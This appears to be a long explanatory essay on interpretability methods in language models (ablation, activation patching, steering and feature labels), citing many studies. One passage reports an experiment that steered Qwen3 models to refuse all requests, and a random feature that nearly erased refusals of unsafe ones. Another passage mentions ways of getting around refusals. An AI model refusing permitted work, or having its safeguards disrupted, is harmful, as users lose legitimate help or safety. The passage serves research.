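An effect is overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it. By the counterfactual definition, neither throw was necessary, so it seems that nobody broke the bottle.

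Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. A researcher can uncover preemption by removing the known cause and looking for components that become important afterwards, which is essentially what Gong and colleagues do. Overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each would be enough alone, is harder to find because there may be no known cause to start from. For example, either of two neurons might be enough to push a third close to its maximum. Removing just one then hardly changes the third, so a search that ablates one neuron at a time will discard both.

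The sure way to catch such cases is to test every combination of components, but the number of combinations doubles with each component added. A pruned graph that Ameisen and colleagues show for one acronym prompt has 55 nodes, and so about 36 quadrillion combinations. Mueller suggests an approach that needs fewer tests, in which researchers ablate active components and also switch on inactive ones to see whether the behaviour appears.

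It is unclear how often true overdetermination occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and expected the effects of most redundant components to add up, so that each has a measurable effect of its own. The components in the first toy model add up in this way. Zeroing a or b leaves the answer unchanged but noticeably lowers the margin, so a researcher can detect both components by recording margins but not by counting changed answers. Mueller still considers missed causes a serious problem, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Single ablations would then systematically miss particular kinds of mechanism.

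### Needed for what?

Ablation can clearly weaken an answer without revealing what the model has lost. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, looking for those whose removal did the most damage, and intervened on them at the last token of the prompt.

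Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin between the two options by a median of 27 percent across the ten questions. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers did nothing. Yavuz also measured all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that the effects of individual neurons added up, with no sign of one neuron compensating for another. The effects carried over almost perfectly to rephrased questions. Zeroing one fixed set of neurons also lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions, where random neurons again had almost no effect.

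This would usually count as strong evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with the values they took on other capital questions, the margin did not change. It made almost no difference whether the correct option had the same letter in both questions. Using average values from other capital questions had no effect either.

The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. They were typically about 2.5 in size, and on any one question they differed from the average on the others by only about 0.12. Replacing them with values from another question therefore changed them very little, while setting them to zero moved them about 20 times as far as they normally varied.

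Ahmad and colleagues have a general way to describe such differences. They treat every ablation as a dose, measured against the difference between a neuron's values on two contrasting prompts. If m is the midpoint of the two values, Δ is the value on the contrasting prompt minus the value on the original, and v is the replacement value, then

dose = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the contrasting prompt. Suppose a neuron is at 3 on a true statement and at 1 on a false one. Setting it to 2, the midpoint, is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which goes beyond the value for a false statement, so zero ablation is a kind of negative steering for this neuron. If its two values were 2.6 and 2.4, setting it to zero would be a dose of −25.

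In Yavuz's experiment, about a quarter of the margin depended on the neurons supplying a nearly constant signal, but the model's answer did not depend on that signal. Intervening on any subset of the 12 neurons lowered the margin by less than half, so the model still preferred the correct option every time. Yavuz also found no evidence that the neurons carried information about a particular country or capital. The constant signal's function is unknown. It may be related to the question format, since the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options.

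Replacing activations with values from other questions can reveal only a dependence on things that vary between the questions, so it would miss a constant signal that the model needs. Zeroing can detect a constant signal but does not separate it from the content of a question. A researcher who wants to know what the model needed therefore has to run both tests. The two tests can agree. When Yavuz used two-hop questions in other models, replacing activations with values from different questions did considerable damage.

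The experiment used only one tiny model and ten questions, plus ten more as a check, and its neurons are not transcoder features. For most features, zero is a more natural value than it was for these neurons. But some features are active throughout a task, such as the "this is a math problem" features that Ameisen and colleagues often leave out of their addition diagrams as necessary but "boring". Zeroing such a feature might well ruin the answer to 36 + 59, but that would not show that the feature had anything to do with 36 or 59.

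### Is necessity too strict a standard?

Ameisen and colleagues argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if it isn't necessary, especially when several mechanisms work in parallel on the same computation, which they often observe. They call necessity "a somewhat restrictive notion" and do not claim that every mechanism they find is strictly necessary.

The first toy model supports them. Neither a nor b is necessary for the answer, so a researcher who kept only necessary components would end up with an empty circuit, although a and b together explain everything the model does. Strict necessity also depends on the size of the model's margin before the intervention. If the constant in the formula were −3 instead of −1, the margin would start at 2, and zeroing either component would lose the answer, even though both components would contribute the same amounts as before.

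Dropping the requirement weakens the claim, though. Nearly everything in a network has some effect on the output, so "this mechanism matters" is much easier to defend than "the model needed this step", and readers may infer the second when the evidence supports only the first. A measured contribution is stronger than the first claim and weaker than the second. It is how far the margin falls when the component is set to a stated replacement value, measured both with the rest of the model free to respond and with likely backups held at their normal values.

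For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could set the Texas features to zero, then repeat the test while also blocking the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin". If the model still answered "Austin" in the first test but not the second, and blocking the shortcut alone didn't change the answer, the model would have two routes to "Austin" and need only one of them.

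## Does it prove that the component is enough to produce the behaviour?

The California swap made the model answer "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt. The California features seem to be enough to produce that answer, but this could mean any of three things:

1. Setting the features this way changes the model's answer.
2. Setting the features this way on this prompt makes the model answer "Sacramento".
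3. The California features make the model answer "Sacramento" on any prompt.

A component is sufficient for a behaviour in a stated context if the behaviour occurs when the component is set to a stated value. The swap shows that the new setting is sufficient for "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt. It doesn't show that the California features would have this effect in other contexts, and another Dallas experiment suggests that they would not. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features unchanged, the model stopped naming capitals. Features for a state apparently lead the model to name its capital only if the "say a capital" features are also active.

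### The prompt supplies the rest

An AND gate is a simple model of this dependence. Its output is on only when both of its inputs are on:

| "California" | "Say a capital" | Does the model answer "Sacramento"? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No |
| On | Off | No |
| Off | On | No |
| On | On | Yes |

The Dallas prompt asks for a capital, so the "say a capital" feature is already on, and switching on "California" changes the answer to "Sacramento". Another researcher could start from a prompt that mentions California without asking for its capital, inject "say a capital", and also get "Sacramento". Each researcher would be right that their feature was sufficient on their own prompt, but neither feature produces the answer by itself.

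Every injection or swap is run on a particular prompt, and the rest of the computation depends on that prompt. The experiment can therefore at most support the claim that the component is sufficient in that context. Testing more prompts can extend the claim to more contexts, but the five swaps by Lindsey and colleagues all used the Dallas prompt and varied the injected features.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for experiments that make a model refuse a request. Such an experiment supports the claim that intervening at a particular place in the model changes refusals under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new ways of getting around refusals.

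### Restoring and corrupting

Many researchers test sufficiency by copying activations from one prompt to another, a method called activation patching. They choose a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a similar, corrupted prompt that doesn't. For example, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome", while "The Louvre is in" leads to "Paris".

The copying can go in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not symmetric. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it.

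Suppose components A and B feed a gate that determines the answer. Both are correct in the clean run and wrong in the corrupted run. Changing A alone then has these effects:

| Experiment | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | No effect, because B is still wrong | Restores the answer |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | Breaks the answer | No effect, because B is still correct |

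A researcher who only restores components one at a time will miss both A and B if the behaviour needs both (an AND gate), and one who only corrupts them one at a time will miss both if either is enough (an OR gate). Heimersheim and Nanda compare OR gates to backup heads, and AND gates to a later attention head that depends on an earlier one.

A late component can also be sufficient in a restoration experiment because its clean activation already reflects earlier steps. In an imaginary circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words and promotes "Prize". The neuron is only the last step of the circuit, but restoring it alone brings back the answer because its clean activation includes the effect of the head. Restoring the head alone does nothing,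 since the neuron still receives the wrong second word. Corrupting either component breaks the answer.

Patching also detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, the components that represent the need to name a country have similar activations in both runs, so copying them changes little. The California swap has the same limitation, because the Dallas and Oakland prompts differ only in the city. It can show at most that the state features are sufficient when everything the prompts share is already in place.

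### A route the model does not normally use

Even when forcing a component into a particular state produces the predicted answer, the model may reach that answer by a route it doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers copy only part of a component's state.

Suppose a component's state consists of two numbers, (u, v), and later layers use only v. The state is (2, 0) on prompt A and (0, 0) on prompt B. Copying the whole state from A into B changes u but leaves v at 0, so the output stays the same.

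Now suppose a researcher copies only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The formula for this is

new state = B + (d·A − d·B) × d

Here d·A is √2 and d·B is 0, so the new state is (1, 1). v has risen from 0 to 1, which changes the output. The prompts differed only in u, which has no connection to the output. The patch turned that difference into a change in v, which was dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but was 0 on both prompts.

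Makelov and colleagues also built a small network in which a patch can produce the expected output through a route the network doesn't normally use. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The second value is always 0, so the signal normally travels through the third. Suppose we run the network on input 1 and patch in the activation from input 5 along the diagonal of the first two values, the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying only the third value from input 5 also gives 5, so we can't tell from the output which route the patch used.

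Signs of the same effect appeared in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was used to train a direction so that copying activations along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The copied activations came from the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order. The direction was in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task.

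Copying along the trained direction reduced the margin between the right and the wrong name by 46.7 percent, but copying the MLP's whole state increased it by 8 percent. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers shrank the reduction to 13.5 percent. Such effects can easily arise in MLPs, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in this one's hidden state have no influence on its output to the residual stream.

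### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Several of the developers of DAS rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024).

One objection from Wu and colleagues is that the test for illusions can reject the right answer. In the three-value network, the normal route is the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output doesn't read leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use this shortened vector to copy from input 5 into input 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the normal route looks like an illusion.

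This calculation depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5 again. But the dormant route's direction also passes the rescaled test, because its readable part lies along the same line, so the test cannot distinguish the two routes in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the readable part of the MLP's state has up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

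Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Copying along the MLP direction flipped the model's choice in only 4.2 percent of cases, whereas they reached about 70 percent with a direction in the residual stream. They conclude that the search found no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three effects of this size together would flip the answer. Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on recalling facts, is easier to dismiss. It trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may have learned only to return one answer.

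The more basic disagreement is about what counts as the model's real route. Wu and colleagues think the dormant directions reveal how a network represents information and are not illusions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between dormant and normal routes is artificial in their small network, since rotating the hidden values turns one into the other. But they argue that such a rotation in a real model would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

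Neither side disputes that a patch can produce the predicted output from a state that the model doesn't reach by itself. The patched state is still sufficient for that output in that context, but we can no longer conclude that the model normally produces the behaviour this way. The comparison with copying the whole state also remains valid despite the objections, because it doesn't require separating readable from unreadable parts.

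*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general measure. It proves that, for small changes, if a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the two-number example, copying along the diagonal raises v by 1, copying along the other diagonal lowers it by 1, and copying the whole state leaves v unchanged.

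Tanyel and Ayvaz then compared DAS with whole-state copying at 18,221 locations in six models with up to a billion parameters. Copying along directions trained with the usual objective, which rewards larger effects, had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. For example, in a test of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a movie-review template, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had 9 percent of the effect of replacing the entire input, while copying along the trained direction had 86 percent. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match a target effect instead.

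At 4,300 locations, the trained direction moved the output, although copying the whole state did not significantly move it the same way. Half of these effects were smaller than 4 percent of the effect of replacing the input. Training can therefore easily find effects that the network itself doesn't produce, but most of them are weak.

Transcoder features are less prone to this problem because transcoders are trained for accurate reconstruction rather than a large effect on a chosen answer. Some of the problem returns if a researcher tries many features or intervention strengths and keeps whichever changes the answer.

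### States outside the natural range

Interventions other than copying can also put a model into an unusual state. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note that Lindsey and colleagues multiply some feature values by up to 15. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured the states produced by three common kinds of intervention, including DAS and replacing activations with a sparse dictionary's reconstruction, and found that all three moved the model away from its natural range of states.

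Such a departure can be harmless, for instance if it lies in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It adds up the outputs of three hidden units and classifies the input as A if the total is above zero. Natural A inputs activate either the first or the second unit, never the third, and B inputs activate none.

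Adding the average difference between the classes is a common way to turn a B input into an A input, and in this network it works for both types of B input. For one type, the total rises to 0.25 through the first unit, as it could for a natural A input. For the other type, the total rises to 0.5 with only the third unit active, a pathway that no natural input uses. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes and miss this difference.

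A hidden pathway can also make an intervention behave differently in another context. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. While the signal was weak, the network still classified the altered input as A. Once the signal rose above 0.75, it answered C. Without the intervention, a signal below 1 would not have had that effect. The intervention itself can therefore make a component that was sufficient on one prompt insufficient on the next.

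The British Columbia swap needed a much stronger injection than the California one, which is a reason to doubt that the model produced "Victoria" through its normal computation. But damage from the injection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model would probably not have produced the province's capital without using what it had learned about the province.

Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping patched states closer to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural states when training DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model. A mild penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. Grant and colleagues warn that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and they recommend testing each intervention in several contexts.

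### What a random-feature control rules out

If random features fail to reproduce a result, as in Birardi and Paulo's attempts to change other state capitals to Austin, generic disruption is a poor explanation for that result. But the chosen features might still work only through a dormant pathway. For small changes, the effects of copying each part of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole state, so copying along a random direction in a state with D dimensions has on average only 1/D of the full effect. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 dimensions, so almost any trained direction would have a larger effect than this, including one that works only through a dormant pathway. The control also doesn't show that the chosen features are the only ones that work, or that they would work on other prompts.

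A random feature is not always a neutral baseline either. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make two small Qwen3 models refuse every request, harmful or not. They tried out features that were active on one example of a refusal and kept the most effective. They then added its direction to the residual stream at one layer, at every token except the first. As a control, they did the same with a random feature. Refusal rates for the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, were as follows:

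| Steering | Safe requests, XSTest | Unsafe requests, XSTest | Safe requests, mixed set | Unsafe requests, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 68.5% | 0.8% | 76.0% |
| Random feature | 3.1% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Chosen feature | 51.6% | 95.0% | 28.5% | 93.0% |

The random feature almost eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, a drop that He and colleagues attribute to indiscriminate disruption. They counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so garbled text would count as compliance. Pushing the chosen feature too strongly also reduced refusals to nearly zero.

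This control supports the claim that the chosen feature raises refusal rates, because disrupting the model with a random feature made it refuse fewer unsafe requests. The same result would undermine a claim that another feature was special because steering with that feature stopped refusals. The comparison is uneven, since the chosen feature was the best of several candidates and the study doesn't explain how the random one was selected. Even steering with the chosen feature was often not enough to cause a refusal, as the model still answered about half of the safe requests in XSTest and more than two thirds of those in the mixed set.

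In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues used a harder baseline to audit two Gemma 3 models. They looked for features that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then filtered out many that tracked the question's format or the order of the options, which left 55 to test. They compared these with random features that were also active on the test questions. Inactive ones would have made the chosen features look good by default, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. For each feature, they set the activation to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations.

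Intervening on the chosen features in the text of the question or the options moved the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 on average, in either direction. Random features moved it by 0.146. The chosen features also corrected more of the model's errors, but both rates were tiny, at 0.189 percent for the chosen features and 0.058 percent for the random ones. At the final token of the prompt, random features had the larger effect, moving the margin by 0.237, compared with 0.154 for the chosen ones.

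The random interventions differed from the others in size and other respects. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for this, the advantage on question and option text combined fell from 0.041 to 0.021, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.048. It remained clear only for the option text. The effects also sometimes changed direction when the researchers reordered the options or changed the prompt's format, so even features with more influence than random ones did not reliably produce the right answer.

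## Does it prove that the human label is correct?

The California swap makes the model answer "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, whatever researchers call the injected features. The claim that the model represents *California* at that step also depends on a label that someone wrote after looking at examples of when the features are active.

Labeling a feature "Texas" amounts to two claims. The first is that the feature is active on text about Texas and not on other text. The second is that it pushes the model towards answers that fit Texas, such as "Austin" when the question asks for a capital. Either claim can be true without the other. A feature could be active on every mention of Texas and have no downstream effect, or it could promote "Austin" and also be active on text about country music.

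An intervention sets the feature's value directly, bypassing whatever normally activates it. It can therefore test only the second claim, and a single prompt tests only a small part of that claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) treats the consistency of a feature's effects across contexts as something to measure separately, and cites earlier findings that steering sometimes pushes a model in the opposite of the intended direction.

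Even on the prompt tested, a successful intervention supports the label only against rival labels that predict a different result. If two labels predict the same result, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the success does not favor either.

### A feature for 6 plus 9

Ameisen and colleagues report that they mislabelled a feature while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. They labelled it "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary examples, partly by looking at what came next in the text. The correct label was "6 plus 9", because the feature responds when the last digits of the two numbers are 6 and 9, which is one of several ways to get a sum ending in 5.

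| Test | If the label is "sum ends in 5" | If the label is "6 plus 9" |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature on 36 + 59 | The 5 in 95 suffers | The 5 in 95 suffers |
| Read the feature's activation on 37 + 58 | Active | Inactive |
| Suppress the feature on 37 + 58 | The 5 in 95 suffers | Nothing changes |

When the researchers negatively steered the "6 plus 9" features on 36 + 59, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Both labels predict this kind of damage. A researcher can distinguish them without an intervention by running the model on 37 + 58, which has the same answer but adds a 7 and an 8, and checking whether the feature is active. Suppressing the feature on 37 + 58 would also work, but only because suppressing an inactive feature does nothing.

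There was also a mathematical reason to doubt the first label. If a feature reads the two digits directly, its input is a sum of one contribution from each digit. Writing f for that input,

f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 6 + 9 and on 7 + 8, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. But 6 + 8 ends in 4 and 7 + 9 ends in 6. No feature that reads the digits directly can respond to every sum ending in 5 and to no others, so the model needs an intermediate step. The "6 plus 9" feature is part of that step, and it feeds a separate feature for sums ending in 5. With the wrong label, the researchers would have predicted the effect of the intervention correctly and still have missed a step in the circuit.

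Ameisen and colleagues could settle whether their labels for arithmetic features were correct because they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every case for a feature about Texas or refusing a request, and the researchers expect labelling mistakes to be much worse for such features.

### Labels that are too broad

A label can also be roughly right but too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders produced narrower features.

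Suppose a researcher suppresses one of these features on a prompt where it is active, and "during" becomes less likely. The label "say 'during'" predicts this, but so does a narrower one, such as "say 'during' before the name of a war". The experiment cannot distinguish between the two labels, because the feature should be active on this prompt under either one.

Grouping features into supernodes makes labels harder to confirm. Ameisen and colleagues built a supernode to explain how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it included a feature that was more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They allow such features as long as one of their meanings is relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable for explaining a single prompt that doesn't mention synergy, but a successful intervention on the supernode then supports the label only for the group on that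 prompt, not for each feature in it.

Automating the labelling does not remove the problem. When Patel and colleagues ran their labelling software on arithmetic prompts, its labels for supernodes were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. The software groups features without using their layer, token position or connections in the graph.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In the arithmetic case, the intervention failed to correct a wrong label, but an intervention can also suggest one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of every transistor in an early Atari games console's processor, a chip that engineers already understand completely.

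"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed transistors from a chip one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that it contains Donkey Kong transistors.

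Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, and only one of the three games happened to need a particular circuit to start. They think the pattern is unlikely to carry over to other games, and suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip were repeating a single operation.

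The Donkey Kong label had passed a control, because the other games still ran. An intervention that spares a few other tasks is therefore weak evidence for a label when the component might serve many untested tasks. Similarly, removing the neurons Yavuz studied weakened answers about capital cities, but those neurons seemed to carry no information about any particular capital.

### How accurate are labels?

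Since researchers cannot label millions of features by hand, they often have a language model write the labels and then score them. A typical score measures how well another model can use the label to predict where the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that a high score is evidence of correlation but does not confirm the feature's causal role.

A high score does not guarantee that a label accurately predicts a neuron's activity either. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. For each label, they collected sentences that matched it and sentences that activated the neuron.

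On average, a neuron was active on 64 percent of the sentences that matched its label, and 50 percent of the sentences that activated it matched the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The original scores did not predict which labels were more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), though all the labels had scores in the same narrow range at the top.

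The reason is that the score came from only ten text excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong half the time, but the score will reveal this only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If a fraction n of all excerpts contain it, the probability is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

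which is about half a percent when one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital, and copied neuron activations from one prompt into another. If the neurons carry the concept, the model should then give the answer that fits the first prompt. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as random neurons. Neurons chosen by number-related labels did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen for responding most selectively to the relevant words. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

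The error rates come from labels for neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the rates may not apply to transcoder features. Vague labels are a problem for both neurons and features. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to". A label as vague as "mentions of pizza and related food items" is hard to refute, so passing a test does little to support it.

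Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether good scores show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, dictionaries trained to reproduce a model's activity at one point in the network instead of predicting an MLP's output. They trained some on ordinary Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and others on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model label 100 features from each dictionary and try to identify where the features were active using those labels.

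In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained version scored better. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, and a dictionary can pick that up. Most features of the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, so their labels were easy to write and often right. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that features matter to the model's computation, not that the features of trained models are meaningless. An intervention provides some evidence that a feature matters, because it tests whether changing the feature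 changes what the model does.

### Coffee and coffins

An intervention can also expose a bad label if the researcher chooses the right prompt. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from public sparse autoencoders, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

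One feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about a funeral, ending with "lowered the", and the model continued with text about a coffin. When they steered strongly against the feature, the model still wrote about the funeral but used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". If the researchers had steered only on prompts about drinks, the disappearance of "coffee" would have seemed to confirm the label.

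Another feature had the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was also active on "exposure" in photography, and steering against it removed the word from a sentence about camera settings. A feature with a label about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

In other cases, a feature's activity seemed to fit its label but its effects did not. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" was active on "Racing Pigeon". When the model was asked for an example of a bird, amplifying this feature changed its answer from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. Testing at just one strength could therefore have made the tennis label look either right or wrong.

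Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee features from layer 18. For each feature, they wrote a list of ten terms that should fit its label better than the other four labels. The matching feature responded most strongly on only two of the five lists. The feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". In layer 15, they found that a feature with a label about climate change was active on almost 97 percent of all tokens.

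The researchers picked these examples, so they show that such errors exist but not how common they are. Other labels held up well. A feature labeled as regret and sadness responded to the expected words, and amplifying it made the model continue cheerful prompts mournfully.

### Detecting a concept without producing it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that features that detect a word are usually not the ones that make the model say it, and the pigeon feature may be an example. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all, and gave each feature two scores.

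Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature seems to promote, which the researchers estimated by passing its output direction straight through the model's final step. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that also appear among these 20. For the output score, the researchers strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the change in

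(1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the best-placed of the 20 tokens, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and very few features scored highly on both. Features in between mostly scored low on both, which is roughly what one would expect of an intermediate step such as "Texas", since on the Dallas prompt it helps produce a different word.

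A feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate amplification had no clear effect, but strong amplification made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted the word "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A researcher who labelled this feature only by the text that activates it could easily have missed its connection to hair.

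The "primary" label was not wrong, though. The feature detects that word and seems to signal to later layers that it has just appeared, which makes "school" a sensible continuation. The label is wrong only if it is taken to predict that amplifying the feature will make the model talk about primary things. Researchers therefore need to state which effect a label predicts before they use an intervention to test it.

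Choosing features by their output score improved steering. On a standard benchmark, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier published results for features of this kind. Part of that gain comes from differences in the test, but in their own runs, adding the selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

One remedy is to label both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) judges descriptions by how well they predict a feature's activity and its effects, and gets the best results by combining descriptions based on each. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores labels by intervention, adjusting the strength for each feature until the model's output changes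 by a set amount. This makes the comparison fairer, because a feature with a weak effect can otherwise look mislabelled.

Features differ greatly in how much a researcher must amplify them to change a model's behavior. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected features that were linked to safety-related prompts and had passed a test similar to Arad and colleagues' output score. They then measured how much amplification each feature needed to raise the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold. In layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, only 54 of 100 did, even at the highest strength tested. The other 46 still affected refusals, which fell substantially when the researchers steered against these features.

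A measured effect of zero can be an artefact. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a check in which a learned feature pointed in the opposite direction to the true one. Switching the feature on pushed the output below zero, and the network sets negative values to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

A successful intervention can also mislead because part of the effect credited to one feature may come from others with different labels. Khan and colleagues found that features with many similar neighbours in the dictionary needed less amplification. They suggest that this is because pushing along one feature's direction with strength α also shifts a neighbour by about α × c, where c is the cosine similarity between the two.

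### What a series of swaps can rule out

Interventions best support a label when they swap in activations from many different prompts, each with its own predicted answer. In a template from Huang and colleagues, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a component represents the year in the prompt, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". An activation from a prompt about 1987 should give "1988".

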